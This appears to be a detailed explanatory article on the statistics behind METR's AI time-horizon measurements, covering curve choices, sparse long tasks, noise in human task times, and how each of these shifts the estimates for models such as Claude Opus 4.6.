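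There is good reason to expect a step, though, because SWAA and HCAST tasks involve different work. A SWAA task ends after one answer and mostly tests what the AI knows. Even the shortest HCAST tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, require the AI to issue commands, read the results and submit an answer in the right format. METR also uses a simple prompt for SWAA and a full agent scaffold for everything else.

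GPT-3 could barely operate the scaffold. In one transcript, it was reminded to put its commands in angle brackets and then wrote several without them. An AI with this problem will fail a one-minute task and a ten-hour task for the same reason, so neither failure is strong evidence of how long a task it can handle. GPT-3's zero on HCAST is a real result, but it may measure tool use more than anything that increases steadily with human time.

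The difference in timing methods cannot explain the step. If HCAST times include more overhead, the tasks are easier than their human times suggest, which should make AIs look better on HCAST. Removing the overhead would make the drop steeper. Guessing could help explain the step, because it raises scores on SWAA but helps little on HCAST.

The size of the step is hard to determine. A chart in the paper plots each task's average success rate across AIs against the logarithm of its human time, with a straight line through the points. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, argues that this line only looks right for SWAA, and that a line through the longer tasks alone would be almost vertical. When a commenter refitted the line without SWAA, the slope hardly changed, going from a loss of 7.2 percentage points per doubling of task length to 7.6. But R², the share of the variation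 that the line explains, fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

A METR researcher replied that R² tends to fall when the range of task lengths is narrower. If every task took 47 minutes, human time could not explain any of the variation, and R² would be zero. The reply is correct, so the slope is more useful than R² here. Including SWAA makes the line slightly shallower, whereas it would make the line steeper if AIs did much better on SWAA than the line through the longer tasks predicts.

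But a straight line doesn't account for the 100% limit on success rates, and most of the AIs are already close to that limit on SWAA. Another fit in the same discussion used an S-shaped curve with free upper and lower limits. Fitted to the longer tasks alone, it levelled off at a success rate of 70% for very short tasks, whereas the thirteen AIs with SWAA scores in the paper averaged about 92%, which would mean a step of roughly 20 percentage points. This is weak evidence, since the curve has four parameters and the data are very scattered. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks hardly get harder for AIs as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes also supports a step, because it suggests that length is not the main reason the shorter HCAST tasks are harder than SWAA.

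### What happens without SWAA

These faults are a possible reason to leave SWAA out. METR has published two statements about the effects of doing so, which seem at first to contradict each other. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the error bars are very wide without SWAA. Two months later, Barry's review of the method's uncertainties for METR listed dropping SWAA among the changes that alter time horizon results by less than 10%.

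Barry's figure is about the horizons of individual AIs, which do not depend on one another. The oldest of the twenty AIs in that analysis is GPT-4. For a strong AI, dropping SWAA mostly removes passes that were almost certain. For the AI with the 12-hour horizon in the earlier example, an attempt at a five-second task gives less than a fiftieth as much information as an attempt at a sixteen-hour task.

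METR's weighting reduces SWAA's influence further. Each task is weighted by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so SWAA's 66 tasks, which belong to only five families, count for no more than 18 tasks from separate families would. When simulating the effect of noise in task lengths, Barry treats the SWAA human times as free of error because they make essentially no difference to the results of interest. Unexpected failures on easy but somewhat longer tasks affect those results much more.

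Kwa was writing about the trend over time. Without SWAA, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have no successes at all, so the fit can't produce a finite estimate for either. The HCAST contributor ran into this problem when repeating METR's analysis with only the HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private. None of the three oldest AIs had passed any of these tasks. When the contributor ignored the software's warnings and included those AIs, the forecast date for month-long tasks was mid-2024, which had already passed. Leaving them out moved the date to mid-2039. After METR researchers pointed out the cause, the contributor put SWAA and the old AIs back, and the date became mid-2030. The contributor also switched from a calendar month to a working month, but this made little difference.

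One of the researchers explained that without the missing AIs, the release dates cover two years instead of six. The uncertainty in a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the dates, so the error bars become about three times as wide. The contributor's analysis also used only 32 of the 170 tasks, which widens them by a further factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. Together, these make the error bars almost seven times as wide as in the original paper.

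Removing SWAA changes the doubling time less than it changes the error bars. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 172 days without SWAA, using AIs from 2023 onwards, compared with 207 days for the full data since 2019. They consider the difference within the margin of error. The comparison removes the old AIs along with the short tasks, so it cannot separate two possible causes of the difference. Progress may have sped up after 2023, or SWAA may have made GPT-2 and GPT-3 look too capable, as the arguments about reading time and guessing suggest. In the second case, the true long-run doubling time is somewhat shorter than 207 days.

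## How failures on easy tasks change the estimate for long ones

A strong AI passes nearly all of SWAA, so dropping the set hardly changes its horizon, but its rare failures on easy tasks have much more influence. The same curve, with one horizon and one slope, has to fit both five-second questions and thirty-hour projects. A few failures on tasks the AI should almost always pass can therefore flatten the whole curve, which changes the task length at which it crosses 50%.

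Any failure lowers the estimated horizon if the slope is held fixed, but a failure on a very easy task can raise it if the slope is also estimated from the data.

### Better results, shorter horizon

In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry demonstrated the effect using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon METR had measured. Barry changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over two hours.

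The AI with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples closely matches Opus 4.6, so it can show why this happens. Its chance of failing a one-minute task is 1.9%, compared with 0.14% if it had the same horizon but a slope of 1. Of these two slopes, maximum likelihood selects the one that makes the observed results more probable. Each pass on a one-minute task raises the likelihood of the steeper curve relative to the flatter one by a factor of only 1.02, while each failure lowers it by a factor of 14, so it takes about 147 passes to offset one failure.

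Without those failures, the curve could become steeper. The q-horizon formula implies that the slope in Barry's test rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The old and new curves cross at a task length of roughly five hours, where both give a success rate of about 60%. The steeper curve is higher for shorter tasks, which lengthens the 80% horizon, and lower for longer tasks, which shortens the 50% horizon.

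A flat curve should fit very long tasks poorly, because it predicts too many successes on them. But TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the AI with the 12-hour horizon still has a 37% chance of success at that length, so the suite can't show whether its curve ever falls to zero. The suite extends more than fifteen doublings below this AI's horizon and only 1.3 doublings above it. For an AI with a one-hour horizon, the suite extends almost five doublings above, and failures on those longer tasks keep the curve from flattening. This is probably why only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon when Barry made the same change to other AIs' records.

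Success on long tasks can also change the estimate for short ones. In METR's January 2026 list of limitations, Kwa notes that an AI can lower its 80% horizon by improving on tasks near its 20% horizon. If it starts to pass more of the longest projects, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% point moves to shorter tasks even though the AI does no worse on any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer, but thinks METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Computing time was another reason to keep the simple curve, since reproducing all the results takes something like 300,000 separate fits.

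### A penalty on steep curves

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's own fitting procedure also flattened the curves. The procedure included regularisation, in the form of a penalty on large slopes. Instead of simply maximising the log-likelihood, it maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. A small β reduces the penalty, so every AI got a slightly flatter curve than its results called for. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

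Barry reports that the penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs and lowered those of weak ones. This happens because a curve fitted to fixed results pivots somewhere among them when its slope changes. A strong AI passes most of the suite, so its curve pivots where its success rate is above 50%, and flattening the curve moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. A weak AI fails most of the suite, so its curve pivots where its success rate is below 50%, and flattening moves the crossing to shorter tasks.

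Suppose one AI has an eight-hour horizon and another a four-minute horizon, both with a slope of 1. The stronger AI passes three-hour tasks 73% of the time, and the weaker AI passes 15-minute tasks 21% of the time. Now suppose both slopes fall to 0.8 while those two success rates stay the same.

| | 50% horizon, slope 1 | 50% horizon, slope 0.8 | 80% horizon, slope 1 | 80% horizon, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
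| Strong AI | 8 hours | 10.2 hours | 2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Weak AI | 4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

The 80% horizon falls for both AIs, and proportionally more for the weak one. This agrees with Barry's account of the real error, which generally lowered 80% horizons and affected earlier AIs' horizons most.

An error that raises the estimated horizons of strong AIs and lowers those of weak ones makes progress look faster than it was. The penalty made little difference to the trend in the first paper, where no AI had a horizon much above two hours.

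### Other ways to fit the same results

Correcting the penalty did not remove the influence of easy failures, and Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. One gave all AIs the same slope. METR's penalty had pulled slopes towards zero without good reason, and pulling them towards their average seemed more sensible. The harder Barry pulled them towards the average, the better the curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, which favoured a single shared slope. The shared slope also makes up for some of the missing long tasks, because weaker AIs' many failures on tasks well beyond their horizons now help to determine how steeply the curve falls for Opus 4.6. This method assumes that success falls off in the same way for strong AIs as for weak ones.

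Several other alternatives leave more room for failures on easy tasks. The reliability ceiling multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a failure rate of one in 200. In the terms of item response theory, this is an upper asymptote of 0.995. Barry took the figure from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, but did not consider the exact value carefully. The Cauchy curve allows for many more failures. It replaces the logistic function with

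f(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

which approaches 1 very slowly. At x = 7, the logistic function leaves a failure rate of 0.09% and the Cauchy curve one of 4.5%.

Another option is to keep the logistic curve but change how the fit penalises errors. If the curve predicts success with 98% probability and the AI fails, the penalty under maximum likelihood is 3.9. At 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9. Least squares, which minimises the squared difference between prediction and result, gives penalties of 0.96 and 1.00 for the same two failures, so they push the fit away from confident predictions much less.

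A further version, the beta-binomial, treats repeated attempts at one task as related. The standard fit counts six failures on the same faulty task as six independent unexpected results. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so attempts are far from independent.

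Barry also fitted four curves that have no set formula. The simplest is a rolling average of the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two in length. Another, local regression, fits a straight line around each task length using the nearest half of the data. Both of these curves can rise as tasks get longer. The remaining two, a monotone spline and an isotonic fit, are also flexible but can never rise.

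For Opus 4.6, the highest reasonable estimate is about 1.5 times the lowest for the 50% horizon and about twice the lowest for the 80% horizon. The alternative fits give 50% horizons up to 35% lower than the standard fit does, and 80% horizons up to 100% higher. The differences are smaller for most AIs. Barry reports the results mainly as charts, but readers can calculate some of the original Opus 4.6 estimates from figures in a later test of noise in human times.

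| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The ceiling lowers the 50% horizon by much less than Barry's rewriting of the short-task results did, probably because Opus 4.6 fails easy tasks more often than once in 200 attempts, so the curve still has to flatten to account for the remaining failures. The shared slope has the largest effect of the four. Its two horizons imply a slope of about 0.84, well within the range for the AIs in the first paper, compared with 0.6 when Opus 4.6 gets its own slope.

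All four estimates lie inside the 95% interval that Cotra gives for this AI, so the choice of curve adds less uncertainty than the choice of tasks. Unlike sampling error, though, the choice of curve tends to shift the estimates in particular directions. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, and many raise the 80% horizon.

### Testing the curves on results they have not seen

A more flexible curve can always follow the existing results more closely, so Barry compared the methods on held-out data. For each AI and each task family, Barry removed all of that AI's attempts at the family, fitted the curve to the rest, and used it to predict the missing results. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because tasks in a family can be so similar that the AI's results on the others reveal the missing one. Barry compared the predictions with the real results using squared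 error and likelihood.

The version with a shared slope ranked first on both measures. Barry concludes that estimating a separate slope for each AI adds noise that outweighs the benefit. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions did about equally well, so this test is little help in choosing among them.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a larger set of twelve accuracy measures. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The shared slope beat METR's standard fit on eleven of the measures. The exception was a measure that tests the 50% horizon directly and counts every task equally. When they gave less weight to tasks from large families, the shared slope did better on that measure too. Barry's monotone splines had done no better than the shared slope, and Nguyen and Fithian suspect this was because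 Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI.

These are good reasons to prefer about eight hours to twelve as the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon. Another is that the shared-slope estimate falls by only 6% when Barry corrects for noise in the human times, compared with 36% for the standard estimate. But the held-out tests, like the suite, are limited to tasks of up to 30 hours, and two curves that agree up to that point may differ a great deal beyond it.

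### Failure as a constant risk

The logistic curve does not explain what happens while an AI works. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that does. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, that an AI has to get every step right, and that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for each minute the work would take a person. Success then declines like the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample:

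p = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is now a half-life. An AI with a half-life of 12 hours succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This is why an AI that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

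Every other horizon is a fixed fraction of the half-life:

q-horizon = h × ln q / ln 0.5

On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord compared the first ratio with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon of 15 minutes was about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is reasonably close to a third, given the noise in the data. Ord judged by eye that the curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic, with one parameter instead of two, and called for a formal comparison.

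Because the curve has no slope to adjust, a failure on an easy task can only shorten the estimated half-life. The curve therefore avoids the problem Barry demonstrated.

People did not fit the curve as well. METR's baseliners had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so with a constant risk of failure they would succeed at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. They actually succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but also that the pattern could come from mixing people of different ability. Even if each person's risk is constant, the weaker ones fail early, so results on long tasks mostly reflect the stronger ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect on an AI's results.

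### A risk that declines

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-risk account because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which has one more parameter:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original curve. The risk per minute falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

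Estimates of k for AIs cluster around 0.6 and have changed little over the years, and progress has come almost entirely from longer horizons. This suggests that the curves of old and new AIs have much the same shape, which supports the idea of a shared slope. For people, k is about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones.

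A k below 1 does not prove that an AI becomes more reliable as it works. As Ord pointed out earlier, a mix of tasks with different constant risks would produce the same declining curve. The cause makes no difference when predicting success rates, but it matters for knowing whether AIs recover from their mistakes.

Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible account of how failures arise.

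### How far the curves disagree

The table below compares the three curves for an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.6, and the Weibull curve uses k = 0.49 so that it also matches the logistic curve at 80%.

| Success rate | Constant risk | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
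| 80% | 3.9 hours | 71 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 28 hours | 121 hours | 67 hours |

The constant-risk model's 99% horizon is about 30 times as long as the logistic model's. METR's data give some reason to reject the constant-risk model for an AI like Opus 4.6. Local regression, which assumes no particular formula, puts that AI's 80% horizon at a little over an hour, while the constant-risk model puts it at 3.9 hours. Since the constant-risk estimate is too high at 80%, it is unlikely to be right at 99%.

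The data are not enough to choose between the logistic and Weibull curves. In the table, their horizons are close at 90% reliability but differ by a factor of 2.6 at 99%. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted separately, and in one of Ord's examples the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord therefore considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

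A ceiling on reliability affects the 99% horizon much more than the 50% or 80% horizon. Multiplying the example's logistic curve by 0.995, with its parameters unchanged, lowers the 50% horizon by 2% and the 80% horizon by 4%, but it reduces the 99% horizon from 20 seconds to 6. With a ceiling of 0.98, the AI would fail 2% of even the shortest tasks, so it would have no 99% horizon. A few faulty tasks could create such a ceiling, and Kwa warns that METR would then estimate every AI's 99% horizon as zero.

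Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three of the 300. TH1.1 has fewer tasks in total than one range would need. METR does not publish 99% horizons, and says the tasks for measuring them would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

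### Which horizons depend on the curve

The choice of curve affects an AI's 50% horizon least when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, because any sensible curve then has to cross 50% in about the same place. AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes are a partial exception. Nguyen and Fithian find that a curve with a bend moves the estimates for some of these AIs outside METR's original intervals. For an AI whose horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, the choice of curve can change the 50% horizon by about a third.

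The 80% horizon is less certain, and for the strongest AIs, reasonable curves commonly give estimates that differ by a factor of two. The disagreement grows when the statistical model also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gets 80% horizons about a tenth as long as METR's, while a statistician who works with METR reports in a comment on that work that a similar approach gives figures twice as long as METR's. The 20% horizon of a strong AI lies beyond the longest task, so it depends almost entirely on the curve.

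The shape of the curve affects growth rates much less than it affects the horizons themselves. If every AI's curve has the same shape, each AI's 80% or 99% horizon is its 50% horizon multiplied by a constant. The constant for 99% is hard to determine, but it is the same for every AI, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. METR's early data fit this pattern. Ord quotes doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability.

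The argument fails if the fitted slopes change over time. When each AI gets its own slope, Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve than the AIs in the first paper, so the 50% horizon has grown more than the 80% horizon. Part of that difference comes from the lack of long tasks. Using the shared slope for Opus 4.6 instead of its own lowers its 50% horizon by half a doubling, or about three and a half months of progress at the average rate since 2019.

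## Tasks that take people days

The curves in Barry's comparison differ most for Claude Opus 4.6 because TH1.1 has so few tasks longer than its time horizon. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, only a handful take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for just five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest.

TH1.1's tasks stop at 30 hours, little more than a doubling above the horizon of Opus 4.6. This upper limit is the problem, since the longest tasks are not unusually sparse. The suite has about 16 tasks per doubling between eight and 30 hours, compared with about 14 per doubling across its full range, which spans almost 17 doublings from one second to 30 hours.

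Long tasks lack measured human times far more often than other tasks do. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the whole suite, or about 66, have no usable baseline. If 26 of those are among the 31 long tasks, METR has estimated the human time for 84% of long tasks and only about a fifth of the others.

Cost explains much of this. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, Kwa wrote in May 2025 that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good new tasks are very expensive to create. METR had already spent over $150,000. The best AI at the time had a horizon of under two hours, so a suite with tasks of up to 30 hours left plenty of room to measure improvement.

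Less than a year later, most of the headroom was gone. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the data had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. These counts are useful because they don't depend on a fitted curve, but they are consistent with a wide range of success rates. If each task is attempted eight times, an AI that always solves four tasks, never solves five and has mixed results on ten could have an average success rate anywhere from 28% to 67%.

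### Confidence intervals near the ceiling

METR's intervals became very wide as the horizons of new AIs approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's measurement on the older suite, as quoted by a commenter on *How to game the METR plot*. METR measured the other two AIs on TH1.1.

| AI | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound divided by lower |
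|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

Barry's analysis for METR describes uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction as common, which makes the upper bound four times the lower, or two doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wider, at 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is more than a year of progress, while Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

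The commenter inferred from the Opus 4.5 interval that there isn't enough data for reliable conclusions. This is a fair point about how long a task Opus 4.5 can handle, but it is too strong for comparisons between AIs. The errors in the AIs' horizons are correlated, so the ratio between two horizons is less uncertain than overlapping intervals suggest.

Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean METR measured it better. METR computes its intervals by resampling its existing tasks, which include no hundred-hour task that the AI fails. The interval therefore reflects random variation in which existing tasks are drawn, but not uncertainty about how the AI would do on the missing ones.

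When METR added Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on the chart that reads, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The limit falls around there because, with only a few long tasks, even a doubling of the horizon is hard to detect. If two AIs have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, and both have a slope of 0.84, the value implied by Barry's shared-slope fit, the weaker one should pass 42% of 24-hour tasks and the stronger one 56%. On six such tasks, the expected numbers of passes are 2.5 and 3.4. Doubling the horizon therefore adds about one pass, a difference that a single broken scoring script could hide.

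METR would need about 46 unrelated 24-hour tasks to reduce the 95% margin of error on one AI's success rate to the size of that difference, even if it knew the slope exactly. Three successful baselines for each task would take about 3,300 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the baselines in the first paper.

### Five research tasks and a 40% drop

Barry's check on public tasks shows how much a few long tasks can matter. Most of TH1.1 is private, meaning METR has published neither the instructions nor the solutions. The exceptions are one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks, about 15% of the suite. An AI could have seen these in training, although METR asks developers not to train on them.

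For most AIs, dropping the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, sometimes increasing it. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally change more than the 50% horizons, and they fall for most recent AIs.

Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 comes from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 already passed one of the five every time. Its successor improved sharply on the other four:

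| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat AI by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Run a small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix an embedding | 50% | 100% |

A curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts a 56% success rate on eight-hour tasks. The RE-Bench results are far above that, and few other tasks of similar length could offset them.

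Barry finds Opus 4.6's RE-Bench scores legitimate. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any public task in the suite, and simple checks found no sign that the AI had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Barry's explanation is that these tasks require the AI to get the best score it can on some measure, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on such optimisation problems in Anthropic's own tests.

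If that is right, the 40% measures how much the horizon depends on the kind of work that happens to be common among the suite's longest tasks. Five of the 31 long tasks reward the same skill. If METR's longest tasks had mostly involved untangling old code, the same AI might have had a horizon of seven hours, or some other length. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the results, ahead of every choice about how to analyse them.

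### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than their ratings

The task lengths themselves are also noisy. Barry estimated this noise from tasks that several people had completed, using the geometric mean of their times as a stand-in for each task's "true" length. About 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of three of that length. Barry also compared METR's initial guesses for some tasks with successful baselines obtained later, and about 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four.

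In the statistical model behind these figures, the error in the natural logarithm of a task's length has a standard deviation of 0.78 when the length comes from one baseline and 1.05 when it is estimated. Averaging n baselines divides the 0.78 by √n, so three baselines reduce it to 0.45.

The figure for estimates may be optimistic for the longest tasks. Barry could only test guesses on tasks that somebody later completed. METR usually has no baseline for a long task because nobody tried it or everybody who tried it failed, and guesses about such tasks could be less accurate.

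Errors of this size don't simply cancel at the end of the range. A task can have the longest rating in the suite because it really is the longest, or because someone overestimated it, and the tasks at the very top will include more than their share of overestimates. This is regression to the mean, the same effect that makes the winners of one round of a competition do somewhat worse in the next. If true lengths (on a log scale) follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation S, and the errors have standard deviation s, then the best guess for a task's true length is

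log(true length) = μ + [S²/(S² + s²)] × (log(rating) − μ)

The fraction in brackets is below 1, so the best guess is always closer to the average than the rating is. For example, suppose a typical task takes one hour and about two thirds of tasks are within a factor of six of that, which makes S about 1.8. Suppose also that METR rates a task at 24 hours.

| Basis of the 24-hour rating | Best guess of the true length |
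|---|---|
| One expert's estimate | 11 hours |
| One baseline | 15 hours |
| Three baselines | 20 hours |

The size of the correction depends on the assumed spread of task lengths, and it would be smaller if METR had deliberately written many day-long tasks. But its direction should stay the same, and it is largest for tasks whose times were estimated, as most of the long tasks' times were.

Overestimating how long a task takes people inflates the measured horizons of strong AIs. Suppose a task is rated at 24 hours but really takes six. An AI with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 will pass it 60% of the time, whereas its curve predicts 40% for a real 24-hour task. Fitting the curve with these extra successes at 24 hours moves its 50% crossing to a longer duration. A weaker AI fails the task whether it takes six hours or 24, so the error has little effect on its measured horizon.

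The 80% horizon shifts the other way, because it is distorted by hard tasks whose ratings are too short. An AI that fails a ten-hour task rated at two hours appears unreliable at two hours, which shortens its estimated 80% horizon.

### Capping the ratings at eight hours

As a crude check on overestimated task lengths, Barry lowered every rating above eight hours to exactly eight. Barry sees good reasons to think that several tasks really take at least that long, so the cap should remove the worst exaggerations. It cannot correct a six-hour rating for a two-hour task, because that rating is already below the cap.

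With the cap in place, the 50% horizons of recent AIs fell by only 10 to 15%. Those of older AIs changed less, as did the 80% horizons. Some 50% horizons still exceeded eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that long horizons don't come from grossly overestimating the length of the longest tasks.

The inference is sound but limited, because once the longest rating is eight hours, a horizon above eight hours lies beyond every task in the data. The capped results directly support only the claim that these AIs pass more than half of the tasks rated at eight hours or more, taken as one group. The slope determines how far past eight hours the 50% point falls, and failures on easy tasks flatten the slope.

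### Adding noise in order to remove it

A more ambitious correction is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". An analyst adds more errors to METR's task lengths, since the existing ones can't be removed, and measures how the horizon changes. If the added noise lengthens the horizon by a regular amount, the analyst can extrapolate back to estimate the horizon for data without noise.

Barry multiplied each task's length by a random factor, with a larger spread for estimated times than for baselines, and refitted the success curves. There were 200 of these altered data sets for each level of extra noise, λ. At λ = 1, the added noise has the same variance as the noise believed to be there already. Barry then fitted

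horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ)

to find the constant c. The noise-free case corresponds to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by e^(−c).

With METR's standard curve, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. That implies a c of about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise would lengthen the horizon by a further 57% on average. The horizons of AIs released before Opus 4.5 hardly change, because their curves cross 50% well within the suite's range of task lengths, where overrated and underrated tasks roughly balance.

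The correction also brings the different curves closer together. The estimates below are for Opus 4.6, after the correction for noise.

| Curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 7h 38m | 5h 20m | 1h 16m | 1h 1m |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 0.995 | 7h 4m | 5h 9m | 1h 25m | 1h 11m |
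| Logistic, shared slope | 7h 51m | 5h 36m | 1h 30m | 1h 3m |
| Weibull | 6h 49m | 5h 13m | 1h 14m | 1h 7m |

Before the correction, the same four curves gave 50% horizons from 8.4 to 12 hours. The corrected horizons are within about an hour of each other, so part of the earlier spread came from differences in how mislabelled tasks affected each curve. The shared slope needs the smallest correction because those tasks had fairly little effect on it.

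On the private tasks alone, all four estimates are close to the lower end of METR's 95% interval for this AI, and two are just below it. Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the results inside the intervals. That is true of each choice on its own, but the choices tend to shift the estimates in the same direction, so making several at once would put the result at the edge of the interval.

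Barry warns readers, with good reason, not to put much weight on the corrected figures. SIMEX extrapolates from noisy data to noise-free data, and there are no noise-free data to check the result against. Doubling the noise also had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon in some simulations but lengthened it by 150% in others. With local regression, some of the noisy data sets gave curves that never crossed 50%, so the method produced no estimate.

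Overall, Barry estimates that correcting for noise might lower the leading AIs' 50% horizons by about 30% (possibly anywhere from 0% to 60%) and perhaps raise their 80% horizons by about 20% (from 0% to 50%).

### The people who did not finish

SIMEX treats errors in task length as random, equally likely to make a task look too long or too short, but METR's practice of ignoring failed baselines can only make tasks look shorter than they are.

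When someone works on a task for eight hours without finishing, their time is a censored observation. Leaving out these observations biases the sample toward faster people. If everyone has to stop after eight hours and people's times have a standard deviation of 0.78 on the log scale, as Barry estimates, the geometric mean of the successful times underestimates the typical time, and the gap grows quickly with task length.

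| Typical time without a limit | Share who finish in eight hours | Measured human time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

With this limit, an eight-hour task and a sixteen-hour task look almost the same. In practice, METR's pay scheme encouraged people to move on early, and someone who quits after forty minutes has shown only that the task takes longer than that. To use these failures, an analyst has to guess how long those people would have needed.

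ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis accounts for the failed attempts, for human times based on only a few baselines, and for tasks that no human completed. Accounting for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

This roughly offsets Barry's correction for noise. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6, the noise correction would multiply its horizon by 0.6 to 0.75 and the other by 1.28 to 1.47, giving a result between 23% lower and 10% higher than METR's figure. This estimate is rough, because nobody has made the two corrections jointly and they may overlap. Still, it is a reason not to treat the 12 hours as a known exaggeration based on the noise correction alone.

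The failed attempts hardly affect the doubling time. Even if the weakest AI got the smallest correction and the strongest got the largest, the gap between them would grow by a fifth of a doubling, while the chart from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 spans more than fourteen doublings.

Including the uncertainty in human times also widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the added error is about 55% as large as the error METR already counted. A single time estimate is often wrong by a factor of two or more, but errors on separate tasks largely average out over a suite of more than two hundred.

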